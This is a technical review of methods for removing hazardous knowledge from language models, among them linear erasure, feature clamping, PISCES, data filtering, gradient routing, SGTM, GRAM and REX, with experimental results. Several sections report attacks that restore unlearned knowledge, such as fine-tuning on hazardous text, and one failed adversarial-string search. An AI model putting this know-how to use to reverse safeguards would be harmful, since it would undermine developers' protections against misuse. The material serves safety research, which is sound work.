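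Parameter decomposition writes a neuron's output vector, or a whole weight matrix, as a sum of simpler parts, ideally with one concept in each. One version needs no input text and searches a neuron's output vector for directions that strongly promote a few related tokens. Other versions split a weight matrix into components and train them so that the model needs only a few for any one input. Infinitely many sums give the same weights, so even a decomposition into simple parts proves little until deleting a part has the predicted effect.

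### Projecting out a direction

The simplest edit removes everything that lies along a direction $r$ of length one:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r$$

This is the same subtraction that left a reading of zero in the virology example. A developer can also build it into the weights by replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - r r^{\top} W$. The edited matrices can't write along $r$, and there is no extra code for an attacker to delete.

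Linear erasure methods choose the edit so that it comes with a guarantee. The best known is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. For a yes-or-no concept, let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $\mu$ the overall average, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the edit is

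$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction differs by 1 between the two class averages, so the edit subtracts one more $\delta$ from one average than from the other, which makes them equal. No linear probe can then achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under standard measures such as cross-entropy. Projecting out $\delta$ with the simpler formula also makes the averages equal, but LEACE does it with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations.

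The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that, along some direction, hazardous texts score +1 or −1 equally often and harmless texts score 0. Both classes average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the score separates them perfectly. The model's MLPs are nonlinear, so they might separate the classes in a similar way. The guarantee also holds only for the layer and the distribution of texts that the developer used to compute the edit.

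LEACE erases a label, such as whether a passage is about virology, rather than facts about viruses. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) notes that earlier work on linear erasure mostly aimed to reduce bias, for example by removing gender from word representations. A guarantee that a label has been erased is more useful for reducing bias than for removing weapons knowledge.

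### Clamping features

Ablating a feature sets its strength to zero, and clamping sets it to some other fixed value. Farrell and colleagues tested both methods on two small chat models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B, using WMDP's biology questions. They used only questions that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, since those answers are the least likely to be guesses. Gemma-2B scored 44.0% on the full test, but only 172 of the 1,273 questions passed this filter.

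One of Gemma-2B's features fired on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%, and setting it to −5 made little difference. The probability of the right answer began to fall between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 99%, but its predictions on ordinary web text had barely changed. Its scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same down to −30.

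With a clamp value of $-c$, the edit is

$$h' = h - (f_i + c)\, d_i \quad \text{whenever } f_i > 0$$

The feature's activation peaked at 10.88 on WMDP text. At that peak, ablation lowers the activation by 10.88, while clamping to −20 lowers it by 30.88, so clamping, the edit that worked, did much more than remove the feature. Ablation failed, which suggests that the model had other ways to reach the answer, although the experiment didn't identify them. It also isn't clear that the model forgot anything. It got the question wrong in 19 of the 24 orderings, about as often as guessing would, but it was 99% confident, which a model that is guessing shouldn't be. Farrell and colleagues distinguish an edit that destroys information, which should leave the model guessing, from one that replaces it, which should leave the model consistently wrong. They say it isn't clear which is easier or more desirable.

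Lowering the overall WMDP score required clamping several features at once. On Gemma-2-2B, clamping 10 features worked better than clamping 20 or 50. At similar WMDP scores, the clamped model lost more accuracy than RMU on unrelated MMLU subjects, though its predictions on web text suffered less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that clamping had side effects similar to or larger than RMU's, and that the autoencoders or the intervention method would need major changes.

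They also ran a control in which the same features detected the topic, but the edit pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. This worked much less well than the original edit on Gemma-2-2B, but just as well on Gemma-2B. The Gemma-2B result suggests that the features there were useful mainly for detecting the topic, and that almost any large push would then disrupt the answer. That is close to what RMU does, with the advantage that a person can understand what triggers the edit.

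Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by clamping less often. They used the base version of Gemma-2-2B and chose features that fired on hazardous biology but rarely on harmless biology. Their threshold clamp acts only when a chosen feature's activation exceeds a small value. The chosen features also trigger their refusal clamp, which changes a different feature that an automated labeller had associated with refusals. The best run set that feature to −500.

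| Method | WMDP biology | Selected MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Threshold clamp | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance performance that the model kept on MMLU by the share it lost on WMDP. The refusal clamp scores slightly higher than RMU, but with the clamp the model lost about 12% of its above-chance performance on harmless subjects, and with RMU it lost none. It would be hard to call the clamp an improvement for a developer who cares about harmless uses.

 

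Khoriaty and colleagues also acknowledge that the way they chose features may make their method look slightly better than it is on biology-related subjects, such as human aging. The refusal clamp sets a refusal feature to a large negative value, which should, if anything, make refusals rarer. Its effect on biology scores is therefore probably due more to the size of the change than to the feature's meaning.

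Khoriaty and colleagues also searched for a string of characters that would make the edited models answer one hazardous question. The search failed against both RMU and the refusal clamp, which they take as a sign that their attack was too weak. In any case, clamping doesn't change the weights, so it can protect only a hosted model.

### Editing features inside the weights

Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed a method called PISCES that makes a similar edit permanent. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, $\sum_i a_i v_i$. An autoencoder trained on MLP outputs should therefore also be able to break down the individual vectors $v_i$, which are part of the weights. The method has four steps:

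1. Find the autoencoder features that promote tokens related to the concept, and check them by hand.
2. Run every neuron's output vector through the autoencoder, which gives the strength $m_f^i$ of feature $f$ in neuron $i$. Call the largest strength in any neuron $\hat m_f$.
3. Select the neurons for which $m_f^i \ge \tau\, \hat m_f$, where $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. In those neurons, change the strength to $-\mu\, \hat m_f$, where $\mu$ sets the force of the edit, then rebuild the output vector and put it back into the model.

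Suppose a golf feature has a maximum strength of 5, with $\tau$ = 0.5 and $\mu$ = 1. If the feature's strength in a neuron is 4, it passes the threshold of 2.5, and the edit changes it to −5. A neuron where the feature's strength is 1 stays unchanged. The threshold matters because the autoencoder never rebuilds a vector perfectly, and small errors in thousands of neurons can add up to real damage.

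Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the models 50 open questions about each concept, and others about neighbouring topics. They then filtered the answers out of text about the concept and fine-tuned the edited models on what remained. The figures below are percentages of the original model's performance.

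| Test | Gemma, PISCES | Gemma, RMU | Llama, PISCES | Llama, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concept | 14.3 | 21.8 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Neighbouring topics | 84.1 | 77.2 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| MMLU | 97.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Erased concept after fine-tuning | 51.5 | 79.4 | 65.4 | 93.2 |

On Llama, the difference between PISCES and RMU was within the margin of error until the fine-tuning, after which PISCES did clearly better. But fine-tuning on text that didn't contain the answers still brought the model back to about two thirds of its original accuracy, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compared the methods on eight of the concepts. Accuracy on open questions was 6.5 on Gemma and 5.3 on Llama after PISCES, against 8.2 and 4.8 after RMU, which supports the view that the two methods suppress answers about equally well.

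PISCES depends on the quality of the autoencoder. It worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features, and less well for uranium, which did not. That is discouraging because uranium is the closest of the four to a weapons topic. Erasing concepts with many selected features also tended to lower MMLU scores more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, once an autoencoder exists, erasing ten concepts from Gemma takes about as much compute as erasing one, and 56 times less than with RMU. This estimate leaves out training the autoencoder, which takes a large amount of additional compute.

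### Editing where the model looks up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) argues that many localisation methods find the wrong part of the mechanism. When a model names an athlete's sport, some MLP layers add information about the sport to the representation of the athlete's name. Later components extract that information and turn it into the next word. Patching methods that measure only the final answer tend to identify the later components. Disabling these components blocks one route to the answer but leaves the information in the residual stream, so the model may still retrieve it when the question is asked in a different format.

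Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the layers that do the lookup. They trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers over which accuracy rose fastest. Probing this way needs a small set of possible answers, so for a second dataset of more varied facts they used path patching to find the components that extract the answer, and then the MLPs that feed those components.

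The edit was ordinary fine-tuning restricted to the chosen components. One part of the loss trained the model to give a false answer, such as that a basketball player plays baseball, and two others preserved the remaining facts and general language ability. The experiments compared several choices of components, most of which had the same number of trainable weights, on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

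The clearest results come from a task in which models were edited to associate 16 or 64 athletes with different sports. When the question format was switched to multiple choice, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than the others, by over 40 percentage points. Each model was then retrained on the true sports of half the athletes and tested on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after lookup editing, and up to 63% after editing guided by causal tracing. Probes also found the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing.

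Other tasks revealed less about which components to edit. When the edit covered every athlete in a sport, most choices of components performed about equally well, and the model relearned too easily for relearning to distinguish them. On the more varied facts, relearning failed whichever components Guo and colleagues had edited. The method also needs a good account of how the model does the task. Researchers have one for recalling an athlete's sport, but planning a laboratory procedure probably involves many facts and several steps of reasoning.

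### Whether location tells a developer where to edit

Locating before editing makes sense only if the place where a model stores something is the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues cast doubt on this in their earlier work on fact editing, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They found they could change a fact by editing weights other than those where existing methods suggested the model stored it. Guo and colleagues reply that some localisation methods are better than others.

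Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided that problem by planting the knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about 90% of a set of invented authors. They then taught each model about the other 10% while letting only a random tenth of the MLP output vectors change, so they knew where the new knowledge was. Finally, they tried to make the model unlearn it by editing either that tenth or a different random tenth.

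Editing the tenth of the weights that stored the facts gave no reliable advantage over editing a different tenth. This was true of four unlearning methods, including RMU, with every p-value above 0.3. Lee and colleagues also trained the MLP outputs to match those of a model that had never learned about the authors, and training the other tenth brought the outputs about as close as training the tenth that stored the facts. A likely explanation is that weights elsewhere can cancel a fact. If one neuron adds a vector that promotes an answer, another neuron that fires on the same prompt can learn to subtract it.

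But cancelling a fact doesn't remove it, and Lee and colleagues measured only the balance between forgetting and retention. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the knowledge came back. They planted personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, giving each group of people its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored how well each unlearning method located those weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

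For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method that Boglioni and colleagues restricted to the correct weights scored higher, at 0.915, as one would expect. More importantly, the restricted method leaked the fewest email addresses when they fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other people and then prompted them up to 200 times for each forgotten person. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the best existing method was equally resistant, so knowing which weights to edit did not always help.

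The two experiments are compatible, because edits in many places can lower a score, but keeping it low may require editing the right place. Two other studies also suggest that localised edits are harder to reverse. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), FRP, which edits selected weights, allowed 1.9 to 4.9 times less recovery than RMU on a small model at similar levels of general performance. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that models edited with a localised method generally relearned WMDP material more slowly than those edited with competing methods, starting from the same score of about 40%, though they still relearned much of it. However, Proud and Fram found that localised edits did no better than untargeted ones.

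Planted knowledge is also easier to target than knowledge from ordinary training, which no one has confined to a known set of weights. Even a perfect map of where a capability is stored would not show how much harmless knowledge uses the same structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats this overlap as a separate cause of difficulty and finds that it increases the collateral damage from unlearning.

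### Whether single neurons are readable

Locating a capability would be simpler if each neuron had a clear meaning, because developers would not need an autoencoder, which introduces reconstruction errors. For several years, most researchers thought interpreting individual neurons was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders.

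In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the thresholds used.

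A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Automated agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

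This gives developers a searchable list of candidates for precise deletion. They could look for neurons whose descriptions mention a pathogen and test what happens without them. But a small rise in average loss is weak evidence about rare knowledge, because the weak activations might matter for a handful of hazardous facts and hardly affect ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026) raises a related concern in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalling that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations.

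inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more. This doesn't refute the claim that individual neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. It does mean that a developer of a larger model would have far more active neurons to check before calling a deletion complete.

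Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, come closest to addressing deletion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

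One of their examples shows why a readable neuron can still be a poor target. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to weaken knowledge of hacking tools could also damage an answer about the Bible, while leaving it in place would preserve one of the ways the model recalls the hacking fact. Neurons may be more useful for checking other people's edits. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used them to show that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

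Boglioni and colleagues recognise that knowledge in an ordinary model may not be localised enough to cut out. They suggest confining sensitive knowledge to chosen weights during training, so nobody has to search for it afterwards.

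## Training a model so that a capability sits in removable parts

A developer can confine a capability to chosen weights by letting hazardous text change only those weights during training, then deleting them. A simpler option is data filtering, which leaves the hazardous text out of the training data. Filtering is the usual baseline because a model can't contain hidden knowledge from text it was never trained on. A method that confines knowledge to removable weights should work nearly as well as filtering or do something that filtering can't.

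### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To find hazardous biology, they had a language model list key terms from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The stricter of two filters removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The milder filter passed the flagged documents in the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training and did not noticeably lower scores on unrelated general tests.

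The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the forget set. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if those models had no suppressed knowledge to release.

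Before any attack, neither filtering nor circuit breakers was clearly better. Circuit breakers produced slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions, while filtering produced slightly lower scores when the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The researchers also added papers rewritten with false biology to the training data, hoping to make the hazardous facts harder to learn later, but found no convincing benefit.

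Filtered models can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions, each asked with and without the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. When given the abstract, filtered models did well, but models with circuit breakers did badly because circuit breakers disrupt how a model processes the topic, whatever the source of the information. Combining the two defences protected against more attacks than either did alone, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

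How much this weakness matters depends on the situation. A user who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. The provider of a hosted model could also use the weakness deliberately, by giving only vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers.

### Filtering single tokens

Filtering training data by document means either discarding useful text along with a hazardous paragraph or keeping both. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tested two methods. Loss masking leaves the hazardous tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never processes them. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small for tests of real weapons knowledge, so Rathi and Radford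 tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder trained on another model, Gemma 2 9B, and picked 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features fired far above their average strength, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any of the features fired. Running the autoencoder over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. This method uses knowledge of model internals to choose the data, and the training itself is almost ordinary.

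At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. The model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the compute. These comparisons probably overstate the loss of knowledge, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them low probabilities regardless of what else it has learned. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their biology scores fell only slightly.

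Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match the unfiltered model. Compared with RMU, token removal required 13 times as many tokens, loss masking 3 times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. This advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the one *Deep Ignorance* found over circuit breakers, possibly because *Deep Ignorance* deliberately filtered too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones.

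After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. This is surprising because a model without medical knowledge might be expected to be worse at recognising medical questions, and so at refusing them. The document-filtered model did not reliably distinguish medical questions from other requests.

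### Gradient routing

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants a second version for vetted virologists has to train it from scratch. Filtering also depends on accurate labels, since the model learns from every hazardous passage the filter misses. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by training on all the text and controlling which weights learn from which passages.

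In ordinary training, a forward pass computes the prediction, and a backward pass computes a gradient for every weight. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass. Suppose part of a layer produces the activation $a$, and $m$ is a mask that depends on the label of the text. The layer passes on

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

The function $\mathrm{stop}$ leaves the value of $a$ unchanged but blocks the gradient from flowing back through it. The sum therefore equals $a$ whatever the mask is, so the mask doesn't change the prediction. But the gradient that flows back through this part of the layer is multiplied by $m$. When $m = 1$, training on the text updates the weights that produced $a$ as usual, and when $m = 0$, it leaves them unchanged.

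Suppose a toy model has one general weight $g$ and one removable weight $r$. Its prediction on a virology passage is $g + r$, the correct value is 4, and the loss is $(4 - g - r)^2$. Training on harmless text has already brought $g$ to 1, and $r$ starts at 0. The gradient is −2 × (4 − 1) = −6 for both weights, so an ordinary step of size 0.1 would raise each by 0.6. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by 0 for $g$ and by 1 for $r$, which leaves $g$ at 1 and raises $r$ to 0.6. Continuing to train on virology until the prediction is correct gives the following result:

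| Training | $g$ | $r$ | Prediction | Prediction after deleting $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before virology text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Routed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Deleting $r$ leaves half of the improvement in place after ordinary training, but after routed training it returns the model to the level it had reached by training on harmless text.

The same example shows how routing can still work when labels are missing. Suppose $r$ has reached 2 when an unlabelled virology passage arrives, and both weights learn from it because there is no mask. The prediction is already 3, so the gradient is only −2, and $g$ rises by 0.2. If a data filter had missed the same passage, the filtered model would have no $r$, its prediction would be 1, and $g$ would rise by 0.6. Once $r$ reaches 3, further unlabelled passages no longer change $g$. Cloud and colleagues call this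 effect absorption. It occurs because the removable part has already reduced the error, which leaves little for the general weights to learn from.

A model with 303 million parameters showed signs of absorption. During training, whenever the next word was "California", researchers let the gradient through only one of the residual stream's many entries in the middle layers. After training, that entry was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words.

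Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to continue stories about forests. They added neurons, routed selected tokens from the forest stories to them, deleted those neurons after training, and repaired the model with a few steps of fine-tuning on other stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering out those stories best withstood retraining on 64 forest stories, and gradient routing only matched RMU after they accounted for the general damage that routing did to the model. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat both methods. However, it worsened performance on the other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it got.

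A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed 20 tokens such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text, more than the 1.69 rise on hazardous biology papers, so at first the deletion damaged the model generally. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the hazardous papers and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the loss calculation hardly changed the 0.18 figure, which suggests that more than vocabulary had moved into the neurons. But the remaining difference was small, and retraining on only two examples is a weak attack.

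### Selective gradient masking and mislabelled text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to reduce both the damage and the leakage with selective gradient masking (SGTM). They had noticed that masking activations, which blocks a gradient at one point, also changes the updates of all the weights further back and fails to protect the second weight matrix in each MLP. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients of the general weights to zero just before the update. In each layer, the removable part consists of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons.

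SGTM divides the training text into three groups, according to how confident the developer is about the label.

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Normal | General gradients set to zero | Removable only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |
| Labelled harmless | Removable weights set to zero | Normal | General only |

Training on the harmless group teaches the general weights to work without the removable ones, so deleting the removable weights should disrupt the model less. The developer doesn't have to label much text as harmless. In the two experiments, the harmless group contained only 25% and 10% of the text outside the target topic, and the rest was used in training without labels.

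In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled to measure how much of it leaked into the general weights. In one run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model after deletion was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked. A filter that missed the same text would have leaked all of it. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

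Shilov and colleagues also tested the absorption explanation by running a trained model on Spanish text without any masks. Relative to the size of the weights, the gradients were much larger in the removable part than in the general part, which supports the explanation. But leakage could be higher in a realistic case, because hazardous virology shares most of its vocabulary with harmless virology, while English and Spanish share few words.

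In a second, more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own article classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM removed more biology than either filter for any given level of performance on other subjects. Presumably, articles on medicine contain some biology, which the weak filter let through and SGTM partly absorbed into the removable parameters. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by an amount equivalent to losing about 5% or 6% of the training compute.

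They then fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other articles, until each was as good at biology as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning biology after SGTM therefore took seven times as much text as after RMU, and the same amount as after strict filtering. The training data had contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Relearning took roughly two thirds of that amount after SGTM and about a tenth after RMU. By this measure, SGTM comes fairly close to removing the knowledge, at least on this small model. However, some of the delay reflects the SGTM model's slightly weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose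 general performance was equally weak, its advantage over the weak filter disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

The models were too small to answer WMDP questions usefully, so all of these results measure how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share the main weakness of filtering, which is that the model could still use hazardous information from its prompt.

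### GRAM and separate modules for separate topics

SGTM gives a developer two models from one training run, one with the removable weights and one without them. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) extends this to several topics. The company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It adds extra neurons to the MLP in every layer, in one group, or module, per topic. The layer's output is

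$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the general MLP, which is always on, and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, the developer can choose among 2⁴ = 16 configurations after a single training run.

On virology text, the general MLP and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, and training always updates the module. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the general weights as frozen on such text, but the experiments froze them only part of the time. In the main experiment, they still learned from half of the batches of dual-use text (text with both harmful and harmless uses). Freezing them more often isolates the topic better but makes the model worse at it when the module is on. On general text, training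 occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. An ideal method would score 1 on everything it keeps and 0 on everything it removes. In practice, methods can't reach 0, because general language skills help to predict text on any subject. In a test with children's stories, a model not trained on one topic had a ratio of 0.65 for it, and a GRAM model with that topic's module off had a ratio of 0.61.

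The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had a module and about 40 million tokens of text. Lisp stood in for specialised code that a developer might want to restrict. GRAM performed close to five separately filtered models, both on the topics it kept and on those it removed, but required training only one model.

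A simpler method did about as well. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the general text alone, then added a small adapter for each topic, which the developer can attach or leave off. But switching on all four adapters at once made the model worse on every topic, while GRAM's modules combined without loss. Adapters were also less effective than GRAM when half of the training text had no labels. The removed topics then had a compute ratio of 0.85 with either adapters or filtering, against 0.60 with GRAM. Absorption again seems the likely reason, since GRAM keeps every module on for unlabelled text. However, the missing labels in this test were spread evenly over the topics. A real classifier is more likely to keep missing the same unusual kinds of text, and no module would have learned to absorb those.

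Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout. For both methods, the compute ratio of the removed topics fell as the models grew. However, the larger models were still better at the removed topics in absolute terms, according to a technical post with the same title as the paper. When each is compared with a complete model of its own size, a 5-billion-parameter model without its virology module is further behind than a small model without one, but it still does better on virology than the small model.

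The evidence on relearning is weaker. After fine-tuning on hazardous text, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while a method that unlearns after training lost most of its effect. However, the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens per topic, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Resistance also appeared to improve with scale, which Anthropic describes as attacks becoming relatively more difficult and expensive. But the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew, so some of this improvement was inevitable.

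All of the scores measure next-token prediction, not whether a model can help with a real task. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and that training could weaken the separation between modules. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company is "not sure it ever will be". Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may overlap too much with general knowledge for any method to separate them. GRAM could be used for open-weight models, since a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. According to *GRAM momentum edition*, an AE Studio newsletter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has pointed to the research as a promising way to make such models safer.

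### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM all require training from scratch, so they can't be applied to existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, a method meant to get a similar result from a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. Each layer of such a model contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Because the experts are already separate units, a developer can add or remove them.

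REX first finds the experts that the model uses more on hazardous text than on general text. In each layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference and scales the originals down to between 30% and 70% of their strength. It then trains the model on both kinds of text. On general text, the router can't choose the copies, so only the original experts process it. On hazardous text, training doesn't update the original experts, and an extra loss trains the router to send the text to the copies. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

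In four of Jin and colleagues' six combinations of model and topic, the copies learned nothing during this training and contained what the originals had contained, apart from a little random noise. REX worked there by weakening the originals and redirecting the router, although Jin and colleagues describe the process as relocating knowledge.

These are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions for three models with tens of billions of parameters or comparable designs, before any further training.

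| Model | Original | Copies deleted | RMU alone | Copies deleted, then RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 41.6% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 33.6% |

Deleting the copies removed only between a sixth and about a third of the above-chance performance. The effect was specific to the copies, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 barely changed the score. But the model could still use most of the knowledge that WMDP tests without the copies, and most of the suppression came from RMU.

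Putting the copies back into the finished Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the copies store the knowledge. But the same copies had made a difference of only 19 points before the RMU step, and they had not changed since. Either the copies and the other weights held much of the same knowledge, or the copies let hazardous text bypass the layers that RMU had disrupted.

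The measured collateral damage also depends on the baseline. Deleting the copies from the finished Qwen3.5 lowered its MMLU score by 2.9 points, but the whole procedure lowered it by 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Over half of the loss in each model came from biology and health subjects. RMU alone lowered Qwen3.5's score by less than one point.

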